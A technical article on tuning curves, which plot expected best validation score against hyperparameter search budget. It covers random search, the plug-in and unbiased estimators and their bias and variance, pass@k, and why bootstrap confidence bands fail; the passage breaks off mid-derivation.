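# Expected best performance as a function of hyperparameter search budget

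## What the curve shows and how it follows from random search

Researchers must choose a machine-learning method's settings by trial and error, and the method's best result depends on how many settings they try. The curve of expected best performance against search budget shows this dependence. Its horizontal axis is the number of settings tried, and its vertical axis is the score that the best of them reaches on average. Researchers can report this curve instead of the score of their single best run, so that readers can compare two methods at equal effort. In AI safety, for example, one way of training a model to refuse harmful requests may score higher than another because it is the better method or because its developers tuned it for longer.

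### What a single best score leaves out

A neural network learns by adjusting its parameters, which are numerical weights, until it fits a set of examples called the training data. Hyperparameters are choices made before training begins, such as the learning rate (how far the weights move at each adjustment), the number of passes over the data or the size of the network. *Random Search for Hyper-Parameter Optimization* (Bergstra and Bengio, 2012) describes the actual learning algorithm as the one obtained after choosing the hyperparameters. A configuration is one complete setting of all the hyperparameters.

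To find a good configuration, the researcher trains the network with several different ones and scores each on validation data, which are examples not used in training. Training and scoring one configuration once is called a trial. She chooses the configuration with the best validation score, then measures it on test data that she hasn't used before. She needs the test data because the chosen configuration's validation score is too high on average. This excess is called selection bias, and it arises because she chose the configuration for its high score, which was partly luck.

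Testing on fresh data removes the effect of luck in choosing a configuration, but not the effect of a longer search. A team that tries 500 configurations will usually find a better one than it would have found in five tries, so its test score will rightly be higher. Someone applying the method to a new problem with time for only five trials should expect a lower score than the published one, but can't tell from that score how much lower. In *A scientific approach to improving model performance*, a guide for practitioners, Google asks engineers to adopt a change only on strong evidence, since an apparent gain may come from a lucky configuration.

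The number of hyperparameter configurations tried can determine whether an effect is visible. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) fitted scaling laws, which predict a language model's loss from its size and amount of training data, to models of 4 to 34 million parameters. With 4 configurations per model size they found no law, and with 16 they could not estimate one reliably. With 64 the law was clear but predicted larger models poorly, and it was accurate only with 256. A team that stopped at 16 could have mistakenly concluded that small models do not follow scaling laws.

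### The best of n trials

The mathematics is short for random search, which draws every configuration independently from the same search space. A search space has a range for each hyperparameter and a probability distribution over that range. Lourie, Cho and He (2023), in *Show Your Work with Confidence*, give a typical one for adapting DeBERTaV3, a pretrained language model, to a new task: a learning rate between 0.000001 and 0.001, uniform on a logarithmic scale, one to four passes over the data, a batch size of 16 to 64, and uniform ranges for two other hyperparameters.

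Each random trial produces a validation score. The scores vary because the configurations differ and because training itself is random, with initial weights and example order that change from run to run. The distribution function $F(y)$, the probability that one trial scores at most $y$, reflects both sources of variation.

Now run $n$ trials with scores $Y_1, \dots, Y_n$ and keep the best, $T_n$. The best score is at most $y$ exactly when every one of the $n$ scores is at most $y$. The trials are independent, so the probabilities multiply:

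$$P(T_n \le y) = P(Y_1 \le y) \times \dots \times P(Y_n \le y) = F(y)^n$$

Suppose 90% of single trials score 0.80 or less. The probability that all ten trials in a search score 0.80 or less is $0.9^{10} \approx 0.35$, so the search beats 0.80 about 65% of the time. For a loss or an error rate, where lower is better, the same argument applies to the minimum. *Hyperparameter Loss Surfaces Are Simple Near their Optima* (Lourie, He and Cho, 2025) gives the probability that the minimum of $n$ trials is at most $y$ as $1-(1-F(y))^n$, where $F(y)$ is the probability that a single trial's result is at most $y$.

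The formula lets us compute the distribution of the best result for every budget from $F$, the distribution of a single trial's result. If we know $F$, or estimate it from the trials of one search, we can work out how twenty-trial searches tend to end without running a hundred of them.

The best score after $n$ trials, plotted against $n$, is the tuning curve. Since $T_n$ is random, the plot needs a summary of it. The mean tuning curve uses the average, which for scores between a lowest value $a$ and a highest value $b$ comes to

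$$E[T_n] = b - \int_a^b F(y)^n \, dy$$

As $n$ grows, $F(y)^n$ shrinks towards zero everywhere below the top of the score distribution, and the average best score climbs towards that top. The median tuning curve instead plots the score that half of all $n$-trial searches reach. For a continuous score distribution, this is the $y$ at which $F(y)^n = 1/2$, or $F(y) = 2^{-1/n}$. It is the median of the scores for $n = 1$, roughly their 93rd percentile for $n = 10$, and roughly their 97th for $n = 20$.

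Lourie, Cho and He recommend the median over the mean. A researcher normally runs only one search, and "half the time you do better, half the time you do worse" is easy to interpret even when the distribution of $T_n$ is lopsided. A very large score with a very small probability can also shift the mean arbitrarily far while barely changing the median. This matters less for accuracies, which lie between 0 and 1, and the mean is more common in the earlier literature.

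The formula $F(y)^n$ assumes that trials are independent draws from one fixed distribution. It therefore does not describe the best score from manual tuning, where a researcher looks at the last result before choosing the next configuration, or from Bayesian optimisation, a family of algorithms that model the scores so far to decide where to look next.

### How many trials find a good configuration

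The same reasoning gives a rule for planning a search. Let $q$ be the fraction of the search space, weighted by the probability of drawing each part, that counts as good. One trial misses the good region with probability $1-q$, and $n$ independent trials all miss it with probability $(1-q)^n$. At least one of them lands in it with probability

$$1-(1-q)^n$$

Random search needs 59 trials to have a 95% chance of sampling at least one configuration from the top 5% of the space. The same chance requires 29 trials for the top 10% and 299 for the top 1%.

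This statistical rule predates neural network tuning. The National Academies' *Testing of Body Armor Materials* (2012) gives $\log\alpha / \log p$ as the smallest sample size for which the largest value exceeds a share $p$ of the population with confidence $1-\alpha$. With $\alpha = 0.05$ and $p = 0.95$, this is 58.4, which rounds up to 59 trials. *Evaluation of Wilks' One-sided Non-parametric Formula Against Analytical Parametric Methods* (Hallee and Metzroth, 2017) reports that nuclear engineers also need 59 runs of a simulation to bound the 95th percentile of its output with 95% confidence.

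The number of hyperparameters does not appear in the formula, which is the main reason to prefer random search to a grid. A three-by-three grid over two hyperparameters uses nine trials but tests only three values of each. If only one of the two matters, six of the nine trials repeat values already tested. An exercise in *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) gives an example in which the good interval covers 5% of the axis that matters. The grid finds it with probability of about 0.15, and nine random trials find it with probability $1-0.95^9 \approx 0.37$. Bergstra and Bengio compared search methods on 100 simulated problems in three and five dimensions, with a target that filled 1% of the space. Some grids did best when the target was a cube, but most grids came last. The success rate of the Sobol sequence, a scheme for spreading points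 evenly, was only a few percentage points above the rate given by the random-search formula.

$q$ depends on the method and model size. In the 2026 experiments of Lourie and colleagues, 7.9% of random configurations came within 0.1 bits per character of the best achievable loss at 4 million parameters, and 28.1% did at 134 million. Using these percentages in the formula, we calculate that a 95% chance of finding at least one such configuration requires 37 trials at the smaller size and 10 at the larger.

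The rule concerns only a configuration's rank, but comparing methods requires the scores themselves, because the same rank can correspond to different scores. The top 5% of configurations may score barely above average for one method and be the only ones that work for another.

### Two methods whose curves cross

Suppose a random trial of method A scores between 0.70 and 0.80, and a random trial of method B scores between 0.40 and 0.90, with every value in each range equally likely. Method A's score depends little on which hyperparameters are drawn, while method B can score much lower than A ever does, or higher.

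For a uniform score the expected best has a simple form. Measure each score by its position $u$ in the range, from 0 at the bottom to 1 at the top. Then $F(u) = u$, the best of $n$ has the distribution $u^n$, and its mean position is $n/(n+1)$. Hence

$$E[T_n] = \text{low} + (\text{high} - \text{low}) \cdot \frac{n}{n+1}$$

| Trials $n$ | Method A, expected best | Method B, expected best |
|---|---|---|
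| 1 | 0.750 | 0.650 |
| 2 | 0.767 | 0.733 |
| 3 | 0.775 | 0.775 |
| 5 | 0.783 | 0.817 |
| 10 | 0.791 | 0.855 |
| 20 | 0.795 | 0.876 |

With one trial each, method A leads by ten points. The methods tie at three trials, and after that method B leads by a growing margin. Three is therefore the crossing budget, the number of trials at which two tuning curves meet and the preferred method changes. Method A is the better choice for a budget of two trials, and method B for a budget of twenty. The comparison misleads when the methods get different budgets and the report doesn't mention it. A team that gives its own method A twenty trials and method B only two should expect to report 0.795 against 0.733, and its readers will believe that method A is better by six points.

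The two methods' average curves cross at three trials, but their median curves cross slightly earlier, at about 2.4, so method B's median is already higher at three. The crossings differ because method B's results are skewed by occasional bad searches, which pull its average down. When each method gets one search of three trials, method B wins about 57% of the time, which is close to an even chance.

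### Reading a tuning curve

At $n = 1$, the mean curve equals the average of the score distribution, which is the score a user should expect from one random configuration and no tuning. A high starting value matters a good deal to anyone who cannot run a search.

A true tuning curve never falls. After $n$ trials, one more raises the expected best by $\int F(y)^n (1 - F(y))\,dy$, which shrinks as $n$ grows, so each trial adds less than the one before. For method B, the second trial adds 0.083 on average and the twenty-first adds 0.001. A steep early section means that good configurations exist but most draws miss them.

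Where the curve flattens, further trials barely improve the expected best score. Bergstra and Bengio used the start of this plateau to estimate how much of the search space is good. On a simple version of the MNIST handwritten digit task, experiments of just 4 or 8 trials often had the same maximum as much larger ones. They inferred that the best region filled roughly a quarter or an eighth of the space, provided that random search had not missed a tiny region with much better scores. A plateau cannot rule out such a region, because a search of 50 trials will miss one that fills a thousandth of the space 95% of the time.

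The curve also shows how many trials it takes to reach a target score in expectation. Method B reaches an expected 0.85 at nine trials, and method A never reaches it. Bergstra and Bengio suggested that this could help with replication. On one of their tasks, random searches of four trials rarely had a best score below 70%, so a reader whose first four trials all scored below that should suspect a problem other than the choice of hyperparameters.

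These readings all apply to a method together with its search space. Suppose researchers already knew which half of method B's space was bad and removed it, leaving scores uniform between 0.65 and 0.90. Method B's expected score at one trial would then be 0.775, so it would lead method A from the start and the curves would no longer cross, even though the method itself had not changed. Lourie, Cho and He list this as a limitation of every comparison based on tuning effort, since any model tunes faster in a small enough space.

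### From trials to hours

When a trial of one method uses far more resources than a trial of another, equal numbers of trials are not equal budgets. The usual conversion multiplies the number of trials by the average resources used per trial, which can be measured in hours, money or floating-point operations (the elementary arithmetic steps of training). This stretches the horizontal axis for the method whose trials use more resources.

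Suppose a trial of method B takes five times as long as one of method A. In the time method B takes to complete three trials, method A completes fifteen, and its expected best is 0.794, compared with 0.775 for method B. When plotted against time, the curves meet at just under four trials of method B, or about nineteen of method A. For a user with a fixed number of hours, method A therefore remains the better choice for longer than it would if the budget were counted in trials.

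Real differences in time per trial can be much larger than fivefold. In *Show Your Work*, Dodge, Card, Schwartz and colleagues (2019) compared logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, with a convolutional neural network at rating the sentiment of sentences, and found that their curves crossed near ten trials. A trial took 1.56 seconds for the linear classifier and 39 seconds for the network, so ten trials of the network take as long as 250 of the linear classifier, five times as many as they ran. Plotting the curves against time instead of trials can only move the crossing to the right. The time comparison is rough because the linear classifier ran on an ordinary processor and the network on a graphics card.

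Average computing time also leaves out the variation between configurations of the same method. When the number of passes over the data is itself a hyperparameter, some configurations take several times as long as others, so Lourie, Cho and He multiply by the average number of passes. Waiting time can also be much shorter than total computing time. Random trials are independent, so a laboratory with twenty machines can finish twenty trials in little more than the time of the slowest.

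### From efficiency curves to expected validation performance

The survey *Hyperparameter Optimization in Machine Learning* (2024) traces random search to work by Brooks in 1958 on finding the optimum of a function. Bergstra and Bengio later made the case for it in machine learning. To show how well searches of different sizes perform, they ran 256 random trials and regrouped them, for instance into 32 experiments of 8 trials or 64 experiments of 4. For each size, they plotted the spread of the experiments' best results, and they named the plot a random experiment efficiency curve.

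They used it mainly to show that random search beats grid search. On eight image tasks, random searches of 8 trials matched or beat grid searches that had averaged 100. Their curves also contained an early crossing between a smaller and a larger search space. When they enlarged the space to include ways of preprocessing the images, random search needed 32 trials instead of 8 to outperform the grid consistently, because many kinds of preprocessing hurt performance. At 64 trials and above, the larger space gave better results. Unlike the later convention, their vertical axis showed test accuracy averaged over the leading trials, with each weighted by its probability of being the true best, so the top of the curve could slope gently downward.

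Lucic, Kurach and colleagues (2017), in *Are GANs Created Equal?*, used the idea to compare seven generative adversarial networks (GANs), which are image generators trained against a second network that learns to tell generated images from real ones. They scored each model by Fréchet Inception Distance, which measures how far generated images are from real ones, so lower is better. They drew 100 random configurations per model, simulated searches of each size by resampling the 100 results 5,000 times with replacement, and plotted the average minimum distance against the budget. No model dominated, and with small budgets they could not separate the models statistically. They called reporting only the minimum distance "meaningless", because a "bad" model with a large budget could beat a "good" one with a small budget.

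The following year, an overlapping team, Kurach, Lucic and colleagues (2018), similarly simulated 1,000 searches for each budget in *A Large-Scale Study on Regularization and Normalization in GANs*, but each simulated practitioner used part of the budget to try settings that recent papers had recommended before exploring new ones. This is closer to how people work, but the trials do not all come from one distribution, so the formula $F(y)^n$ no longer applies to the whole search.

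Dodge and colleagues returned to pure random search and replaced the simulated searches with a direct calculation. They wrote for researchers in natural language processing, who mostly published the test score of one winning model. Instead of that score, or alongside it, they proposed reporting the average best validation score after $n$ trials, which they named expected validation performance. This is the same as the mean tuning curve. They asked authors to plot it for every $n$ from 1 to $B$, the number of trials actually run. A team that has done a random search already has all $B$ validation scores, so plotting the curve requires no further training.

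## Estimating the curve from one hyperparameter search

The tuning curve depends on the unknown score distribution $F$, so a researcher has to estimate the curve from the $B$ validation scores in her search. Three estimators do this, and they differ in how they count the smaller searches she might have run instead. At budgets close to $B$, the choice of estimator can change which of two models appears better.

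### One search contains many smaller ones

The most direct way to measure the expected best of $n$ trials is to run many separate searches and average their best scores. *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) describes an ideal estimator of this kind, which repeats the whole hyperparameter search for every measurement. Twenty repetitions of a 50-trial search would take 1,000 training runs, more than most researchers have the compute for.

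Random search doesn't need to be repeated to estimate the curve. Its trials are independent draws from one distribution, so any ten trials from a 50-trial search, chosen without looking at their scores, are themselves a random search of ten trials. There are about 10 billion such groups. They overlap heavily, so they hold far less information than 10 billion separate searches would, but averaging over them uses all fifty scores. *Show Your Work* (Dodge et al., 2019) uses this property to estimate the curve at every $n$ up to $B$ from the trials of a single random search.

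The method cannot estimate the curve beyond $B$ because $B$ trials contain no group larger than $B$. Walder and Karkhanis (2025) prove in *Pass@K Policy Optimization* that no unbiased method can avoid this limit when trials either pass or fail. If each trial passes with probability $p$, at least one of $n$ passes with probability $1-(1-p)^n$, which is a polynomial of degree $n$ in $p$. Kolmogorov (1950) showed that $B$ pass/fail results allow an unbiased estimate of a polynomial in $p$ only if its degree is at most $B$. Estimating the curve beyond $B$ therefore requires accepting some bias or assuming something about the shape of $F$.

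### Three ways to count

The scores, sorted from lowest to highest, are $X_{(1)} \le X_{(2)} \le \dots \le X_{(B)}$. Each estimator is an average of these scores, weighted by each score's estimated probability of being the best of $n$. In *Expected Validation Performance and Estimation of a Random Variable's Maximum*, Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2021) derive all three sets of weights by counting what share of all possible groups of $n$ scores contains nothing above $X_{(k)}$. That share depends on whether a group may contain the same trial twice, and on whether the same scores in a different order count as a different group.

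**V, the plug-in estimator.** Here repetition is allowed and order counts, as if someone drew a score, put it back and drew again. There are $B^n$ possible sequences of draws, and $k^n$ of them use only the lowest $k$ scores. The weight on the $j$-th lowest score is the share for $k=j$ minus the share for $k=j-1$:

$$v_j = \frac{j^n - (j-1)^n}{B^n}$$

In *Show Your Work*, Dodge and colleagues had derived the same formula by taking $F(y)^n$ and replacing the unknown $F(y)$ with the fraction of observed scores that are at most $y$. Lucic and colleagues simulated searches, and their estimate approaches V as the number of simulations grows. Calculating V directly removes the random error from simulating only a few thousand searches, but not the error from having only $B$ trials.

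**U, the unbiased estimator.** Here a group contains $n$ different trials, and order doesn't matter. There are $\binom{B}{n}$ groups, read "$B$ choose $n$". The $j$-th lowest score is the best of a group when the other $n-1$ members all come from the $j-1$ scores below it, so its weight is

$$u_j = \frac{\binom{j-1}{n-1}}{\binom{B}{n}}$$

Counting different orders separately would not change U, because every group of $n$ different trials has the same number of orders.

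**W.** Here repetition is allowed but order doesn't matter, which gives $\binom{B+n-1}{n}$ groups and the weights

$$w_j = \frac{\binom{j+n-2}{n-1}}{\binom{B+n-1}{n}}$$

W overstates how often a search repeats a trial. Two independent draws produce a given pair of different trials twice as often as they produce one given trial twice, because the different trials can come in either order, but W counts each outcome once. Dodge and colleagues introduced W in their 2021 paper to see what happens when only one of the two counting assumptions changes.

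Suppose a search of four trials gives scores of 0.50, 0.60, 0.70 and 0.80, and we want to estimate the expected best of two. Of the six pairs of different trials, one has a best score of 0.60, two have 0.70 and three have 0.80, which gives the weights of U. The other columns come from 16 ordered draws for V and 10 unordered draws for W.

| Score | Weight in V | Weight in U | Weight in W |
|---|---|---|---|
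| 0.50 | 1/16 | 0 | 1/10 |
| 0.60 | 3/16 | 1/6 | 2/10 |
| 0.70 | 5/16 | 2/6 | 3/10 |
| 0.80 | 7/16 | 3/6 | 4/10 |
| **Estimate for $n=2$** | **0.7125** | **0.7333** | **0.70** |

The same calculation for every budget up to four gives three curves:

| Trials $n$ | V | U | W |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.650 | 0.650 | 0.650 |
| 2 | 0.713 | 0.733 | 0.700 |
| 3 | 0.744 | 0.775 | 0.725 |
| 4 | 0.762 | 0.800 | 0.740 |

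All three curves start at the mean of the scores and then separate. At $n=4$ there is only one way to choose four different trials, so U equals the best observed score, 0.80. V is 0.762 because four draws with replacement miss the best score with probability $(3/4)^4$, or about 32%.

The three estimates generally differ mostly because they put different weights on the best score. The weight is $n/B$ for U, $1-(1-1/B)^n$ for V and $n/(B+n-1)$ for W. With $B=50$ trials and a budget of $n=5$, the weights are 10%, 9.6% and 9.3%, so the estimates will be close. In a long search with $n=B$, the weights are 100%, about 63% and about 50%.

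The weights of U can be computed without the enormous binomial coefficients. The best score has weight $n/B$, and multiplying the weight of the $j$-th score by $(j-n)/(j-1)$ gives the weight of the $(j-1)$-th. When lower scores are better, the scores should be sorted in the opposite order.

Three errors in the papers affect anyone implementing the estimators from the published formulas. The 2019 formula for V computes the observed distribution from only $n$ scores, although the released code correctly uses all $B$. A formula for V in the 2020 paper that introduced U sums over only the draws in ascending order, when it should sum over all $B^n$ draws. The 2021 paper defines $X_{(i)}$ as the $i$-th largest score, but its formulas need the $i$-th smallest.

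U is exact when the search space is a finite grid of $B$ configurations and the researcher has run all of them. If someone later runs the same grid in random order and each configuration gets the same score as before, their expected best score after $n$ trials is U. For example, if the four scores above came from a complete two-by-two grid, the expected best of two trials would be 0.7333. V would be exact for someone who drew configurations from that grid at random with replacement.

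### Why V is too low on average

*Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work* (Tang, Lee and colleagues, 2020) introduces U and proves that V is biased downwards by showing that U is unbiased and that V is never above U.

Any $n$ different trials are $n$ independent draws from $F$, so the expected value of their maximum is $E[T_n]$, the height of the true curve. U is an average of such maxima, so its expected value is also $E[T_n]$, which makes it unbiased. This holds even when the maxima share trials, because the expected value of an average is the average of the expected values, whether or not the quantities are independent.

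Now compare the total weight that each estimator gives to the $k$ lowest scores, for any $k$ below $B$. In V the total is $(k/B)^n$. In U it is $\binom{k}{n}/\binom{B}{n}$, which is zero when $k$ is less than $n$. Otherwise, dividing U's total by V's gives

$$\frac{\binom{k}{n}/\binom{B}{n}}{(k/B)^n} = \prod_{i=1}^{n-1} \frac{1-i/k}{1-i/B}$$

Since $k < B$, every factor on the right is below one. So for any budget above one trial and any such $k$, U gives less weight than V to the bottom $k$ scores and more to the scores above them. In the four-score example at $n=2$, the bottom three scores have $1/2$ of the weight in U and $9/16$ in V.

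More weight on higher scores means a higher estimate. To see by how much, write $C_k$ for the total weight on the $k$ lowest scores. Any of the three estimates is then

$$X_{(B)} - \sum_{k=1}^{B-1} C_k \left( X_{(k+1)} - X_{(k)} \right)$$

which starts from the best score and subtracts a share of each gap between neighbouring scores. V has the larger $C_k$ at every gap, so it is below U whenever the scores are not all equal. Because U is right on average, V must be too low on average. Dodge and colleagues proved in the same way that W is at or below V.

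Because of the gaps in this formula, V's bias differs between methods. If two methods' scores have the same pattern but one method's are spread five times as widely, V's bias is five times as large for that method. The bias therefore most disadvantages methods that are hard to tune, whose scores vary a lot from one configuration to the next.

Methods A and B from the earlier illustration show the effect. Method A's scores were uniform between 0.70 and 0.80 and method B's between 0.40 and 0.90, and their true mean curves crossed at three trials. Suppose many laboratories each run a five-trial search for each method, and the V curves are averaged by method. At $n=4$ the averages are 0.774 for method A and 0.769 for method B, although the true values are 0.780 and 0.800. The averaged curves cross between four and five trials instead of at three. With 25 trials per search, they would cross at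 about 3.2.

### Simulations with a known true curve

Tang and colleagues then tested whether the bias matters for realistic scores. To measure an estimator's error, they needed to know the true curve, so they built artificial score distributions from real searches. They ran a hyperparameter search, fitted a smooth density to its scores (a kernel density estimate), and treated that density as the true score distribution, from which they could draw as many simulated searches as they wanted.

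They did this for four models. Two classified Reuters news documents: a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a simple neural network, and a long short-term memory network (LSTM), which reads text word by word. The MLP had 145 real trials and the LSTM had 152, scored by F1, a measure of classification quality between 0 and 1. The other two were LSTMs that classified sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. One represented words with GloVe, which gives each word a fixed list of numbers, and had 114 trials. The other used ELMo, in which the numbers also depend on the surrounding words, and had 84 trials.

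The curves for the sentiment models didn't cross, because ELMo was better at every number of trials. On the news documents, the LSTM was harder to tune than the MLP but better after enough trials, so the curves crossed and an estimate could get the crossing wrong. This happened when Tang and colleagues simulated many searches of 25 trials and averaged the V estimates. From $n=20$ to $n=25$, the average estimate was higher for the MLP, although the true curve was higher for the LSTM. Averaging over more searches would not have corrected this, because averaging reduces random error but not bias.

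The direction of the mistake fits the argument about spread. The fitted MLP scores ran from 0.72 to 0.82 and the fitted LSTM scores from −0.18 to 1.08, so V understated the LSTM by much more. But F1 can't be negative or exceed 1, so part of the LSTM's simulated distribution consisted of impossible scores. The scores above 1 raise its true curve at large budgets, where the failure appeared. When Lourie and colleagues reused these data in *Show Your Work with Confidence*, they corrected the fit to respect the limits of F1. The failure at 25 trials shows that V's bias can reverse a comparison, but it is weak evidence about how often this happens with real LSTM scores.

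In a second test, Tang and colleagues counted how often V was below the true value. They drew 5,000 simulated searches of 50 trials for each budget from 1 to 50. As the budget grew, V was soon too low in most searches, especially for the MLP. They suggested that the MLP's estimates varied less between searches and so were more consistently too low.

An unbiased estimator doesn't necessarily underestimate the true value 50% of the time, although they described that as the expected result. Its errors cancel on average, so a few large errors in one direction can balance many small ones in the other. For uniform scores and $n=B=50$, U is unbiased but falls below the true value only about 37% of the time. The frequency of underestimates is therefore an imperfect measure of bias, though the proof that V is biased doesn't depend on it.

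### The case for accepting some bias

The researchers who had proposed V replied in 2021. Dodge and colleagues accepted the proof, but argued that a researcher with one search should care about the total error of her estimate. The usual measure is the mean squared error, which is the average squared distance between estimate and truth:

$$\text{mean squared error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}$$

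The variance measures how much the estimate changes from one search to another. An estimator with a small bias and a low variance can be closer to the truth on average than an unbiased one with a high variance.

They compared the three estimators on synthetic scores. They drew 100,000 values from a bell curve with mean 0.6 and standard deviation 0.07, then sampled 10,000 of these as the full set of possible scores. For each budget from 1 to 30, they found the true expected best from 50,000 simulated searches. They then simulated 10,000 searches of $B=30$ trials and calculated V, U and W for each.

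U was unbiased but had the highest variance, while W had the largest bias and the lowest variance. V had the lowest mean squared error. The differences grew with $n$.

At $n=B=30$, U is the best of the thirty scores, while V puts 64% of its weight on the best score, 24% on the second and 8% on the third. In the thin upper tail of a bell curve, the best score varies more between searches than the second or third, so averaging across several scores makes V steadier than U.

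This advantage depends on the shape of the score distribution, and Dodge and colleagues simulated only one shape. If the scores are uniform instead, the best of thirty is usually very close to the maximum possible score and varies less than the scores below it. V mixes in those lower scores, which makes it more variable than U as well as too low. An exact calculation for this case at $n=B=30$ gives V a mean squared error about 43% larger than U's. The 2021 simulation shows that an unbiased estimator can have the larger error, but it doesn't establish that V is more accurate for machine-learning scores in general.

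Their other experiment used real scores to measure how often each estimator leads to the wrong choice between two models. They ran 100 random trials each of a convolutional neural network and a linear bag-of-embeddings model, which ignores word order. Both models rated the sentiment of sentences on a five-point scale. According to the paper, the convolutional network had the higher curve at every budget up to 100 under all three estimators, so they treated it as the correct choice.

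They then simulated smaller budgets. For every budget $B$ from 15 to 30, they drew 50,000 small searches from each model's 100 real trials and compared the models at $n=B$. At every budget, the linear model came out ahead more often with U than with V or W. Based on both experiments, they recommended V.

This design improves on both sets of simulations because its scores come from actual training runs and it measures the mistake a reader cares about. But it tests only the last point of the curve. At $n=B$, U is the best observed score, so using it there is the same as the old practice of comparing two best runs. The experiment shows that this comparison is less stable than one based on the top few scores. It doesn't show that U makes more mistakes at smaller budgets, where U, like V, puts weight on many scores and the two estimates are close.

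A single pair of models also can't show whether an estimator picks the better model because its estimates vary little or because its bias happens to favour that model. V favours the model whose scores are less spread out, so its bias pushes towards the right answer only when that model is the better one, which it isn't in the LSTM example. Finding out which estimator makes fewer mistakes overall would require pairs of both kinds.

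The published results also contain a contradiction. The appendix lists a best validation accuracy of 41.3 for the convolutional network and 42.7 for the linear model. U at $n=100$ equals the best of the 100 scores, so the linear model should lead at the end of the U curve, contrary to the text. If the tables are right, some of U's supposed mistakes may come from a single very good trial of the linear model. A search of 15 to 30 trials drawn from the 100 would include that trial roughly 14% to 30% of the time.

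### Pass/fail scores and pass@k

The choice between U and V also arises in code generation, where researchers measure pass@$k$, the probability that at least one of a language model's $k$ attempts at a programming problem passes a set of tests. If an attempt scores 1 when it passes and 0 when it fails, pass@$k$ is the expected best of $k$ scores. Plotted against $k$, it is therefore a tuning curve with attempts in place of trials.

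Suppose $c$ of $B$ attempts pass. A group of $n$ different attempts has a best score of 0 only if all $n$ come from the $B-c$ failures, so U becomes

$$1 - \frac{\binom{B-c}{n}}{\binom{B}{n}}$$

*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) used this formula to test Codex, a version of GPT trained on public code. Chen and colleagues generated 200 attempts at each of 164 programming problems and estimated pass@$k$ for $k$ up to 100. Earlier work had generated only $k$ attempts per problem and counted the problems with at least one success. That estimate is unbiased too, but they rejected it because it can vary a lot.

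For pass/fail scores, V becomes $1-(1-c/B)^n$, which puts the observed pass rate into the formula for the true probability. Chen and colleagues showed that this estimate is consistently too low, and that the gap doesn't fully close even when the number of attempts is more than five times $k$.

They also pointed out that V can make a model seem better when a team generates more attempts. Suppose a model passes 10% of the time, so its true pass@10 is 0.651. V averages 0.494 with 10 attempts and 0.617 with 50, so two teams testing the same model could report results twelve points apart. U averages 0.651 for both. Tuning curves have the same problem when one method has had a longer search than another. If the methods' scores are otherwise alike, V underestimates the one with fewer trials by more.

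Averaging strengthens the case for U. Chen and colleagues averaged their estimates over 164 problems, which cancels much of the random error in the individual estimates but doesn't cancel bias that is in the same direction on every problem. Dodge and colleagues' argument for V is strongest for one search on one task and weakens when a study averages over many tasks.

More recent work applies U to scores that aren't just pass or fail. Walder and Karkhanis use its weights to train language models for the best of several attempts instead of the average attempt. *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the same weights to compute an evaluation metric it calls best-of-$k$, and notes that this is identical to pass@$k$ for pass/fail rewards.

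### When V and U disagree

V and U sometimes give different estimates of the budget at which one method overtakes another. Lourie and colleagues drew 25 trials each from the MLP and LSTM results on Reuters. The LSTM overtook the MLP after 20 trials under V and after 13 under U. When they repeated the analysis with another 25 trials from each model, neither estimator showed a crossing.

So changing the sample mattered more than changing the estimator. Within each sample, V and U agreed about whether the LSTM eventually wins, so comparing them would not have shown the researcher that 25 trials were too few to tell. Lourie and colleagues conclude from the earlier studies that neither estimator is "uniformly more correct". They advise redesigning the experiment, for instance with a larger sample, if the two estimators lead to different conclusions.

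Running more trials than the largest budget of interest reduces the disagreement. For method B in the illustration above, V's average shortfall at a budget of ten is 2.2 points when the search had ten trials and 0.4 points when it had fifty.

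## How uncertain an estimated curve is

A second search of the same length would give a different estimated curve, and sometimes a different winner, as happened with the two 25-trial samples from the Reuters classifiers. Either plot alone would have looked like a reliable result, because a single line doesn't show how far it may be from the true curve.

Lourie and colleagues also drew a confidence band around each curve for both samples. A confidence band is a region, computed from the same 25 scores as the curve, that contains the true curve with a stated probability. Even at 50% confidence, the bands were too wide to settle which model was better, so a researcher with either sample would have learned that she needed more trials.

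### Why the bootstrap fails for a maximum

The bootstrap is the usual way to measure an estimate's uncertainty. It draws $B$ scores with replacement from the $B$ observed scores, recalculates the estimate, and repeats this thousands of times. The middle 95% of the results serves as a 95% confidence interval. Lucic and colleagues used bootstrap intervals for their GAN curves.

Tang and colleagues tested this method on their artificial score distributions, whose true curves they knew. For each budget they simulated 1,000 searches of 50 trials, resampled each search 5,000 times, and counted how many of the 95% intervals for V contained the true value. By $n=20$, only about 70% did. Lourie and colleagues repeated the test with 4,096 simulated searches and included U. For both estimators, coverage was close to 95% at the start of the curve and then fell steeply. Because U is unbiased, V's bias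 can't fully explain the low coverage.

The main problem with the bootstrap is that no resample contains a score above the best one observed. Suppose a researcher runs 50 trials and later runs 20 more. All 70 scores come from the same distribution, so there is a 20/70, or about 29%, chance that the best is among the last 20. The distribution of the first 50 scores puts this probability at zero. A longer search doesn't help if the budget of interest grows with it, since 200 new trials also have a 29% chance of beating an earlier 500. The bootstrap works much better when the budget $n$ is small compared with the number of trials $B$, because the estimate then depends on many scores below the maximum.

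Tang and colleagues also proved that if a fixed set of observed scores doesn't include the highest possible score, the largest error in the estimated distribution of the best of $n$ approaches 1 as $n$ grows. They stated the theorem for growth in both $n$ and $B$, but increasing $B$ tends to reduce this error, because more trials bring the best observed score closer to the highest possible one.

Resampling also gives the best observed score too much weight. That score is included in a resample of size $B$, and is therefore its maximum, about 63% of the time. V gives the score the same weight at $n=B$. Rakhsha, Madan and colleagues (2025) had the same problem in *Majority of the Bests* when they used an imperfect scoring model to choose among a language model's answers. Full-size resampling would have given at least 63% probability to whichever answer happened to score highest, so they drew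 smaller resamples.

Statisticians call this remedy the m-out-of-n bootstrap. *moonboot* (Dalitz and Lögler, 2024) lists extreme values among the standard cases where the ordinary bootstrap fails. It explains that the remedy's coverage depends on the size of the resamples, for which there are several competing rules, and that the user must know how fast the estimate's error shrinks as the sample grows. For a maximum, that rate depends on how thinly the scores are spread near the top of $F$, which a researcher with one search doesn't know.

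### From bounds on F to a band for the curve

Lourie and colleagues avoid resampling and build the band in three steps. They begin with two functions, here called $L$ and $H$, that they compute from the scores so that, with probability 95% for example,

$$L(y) \le F(y) \le H(y) \quad \text{for every } y \text{ at once}$$

Next they raise everything to the power $n$, which keeps the order:

$$L(y)^n \le F(y)^n \le H(y)^n$$

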